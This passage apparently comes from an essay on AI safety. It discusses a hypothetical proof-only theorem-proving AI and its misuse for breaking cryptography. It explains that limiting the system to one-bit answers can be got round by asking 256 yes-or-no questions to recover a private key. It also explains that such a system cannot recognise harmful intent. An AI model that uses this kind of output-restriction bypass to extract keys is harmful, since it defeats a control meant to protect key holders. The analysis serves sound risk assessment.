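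A proof-only system would miss some attacks, since cryptographers also use methods that work in practice even though nobody can prove they always will. It also couldn't find the victim's messages or forge a bank transfer, but its operators could do both themselves.

Restricting the prover's output to one bit helps defenders more than attackers, because a designer may withdraw a cryptographic scheme after learning only that a fast attack exists. But it doesn't stop a patient attacker, who could recover a 256-bit private key by asking 256 yes-or-no questions.

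This kind of misuse is harder to prevent because a proof-only system has no information about what a problem is for. A general model may recognise a request to break a bank's key and refuse it, but a proof-only system receives the same request as a problem about whole numbers. The only safeguard is therefore control over who can submit theorems and who can copy the system.
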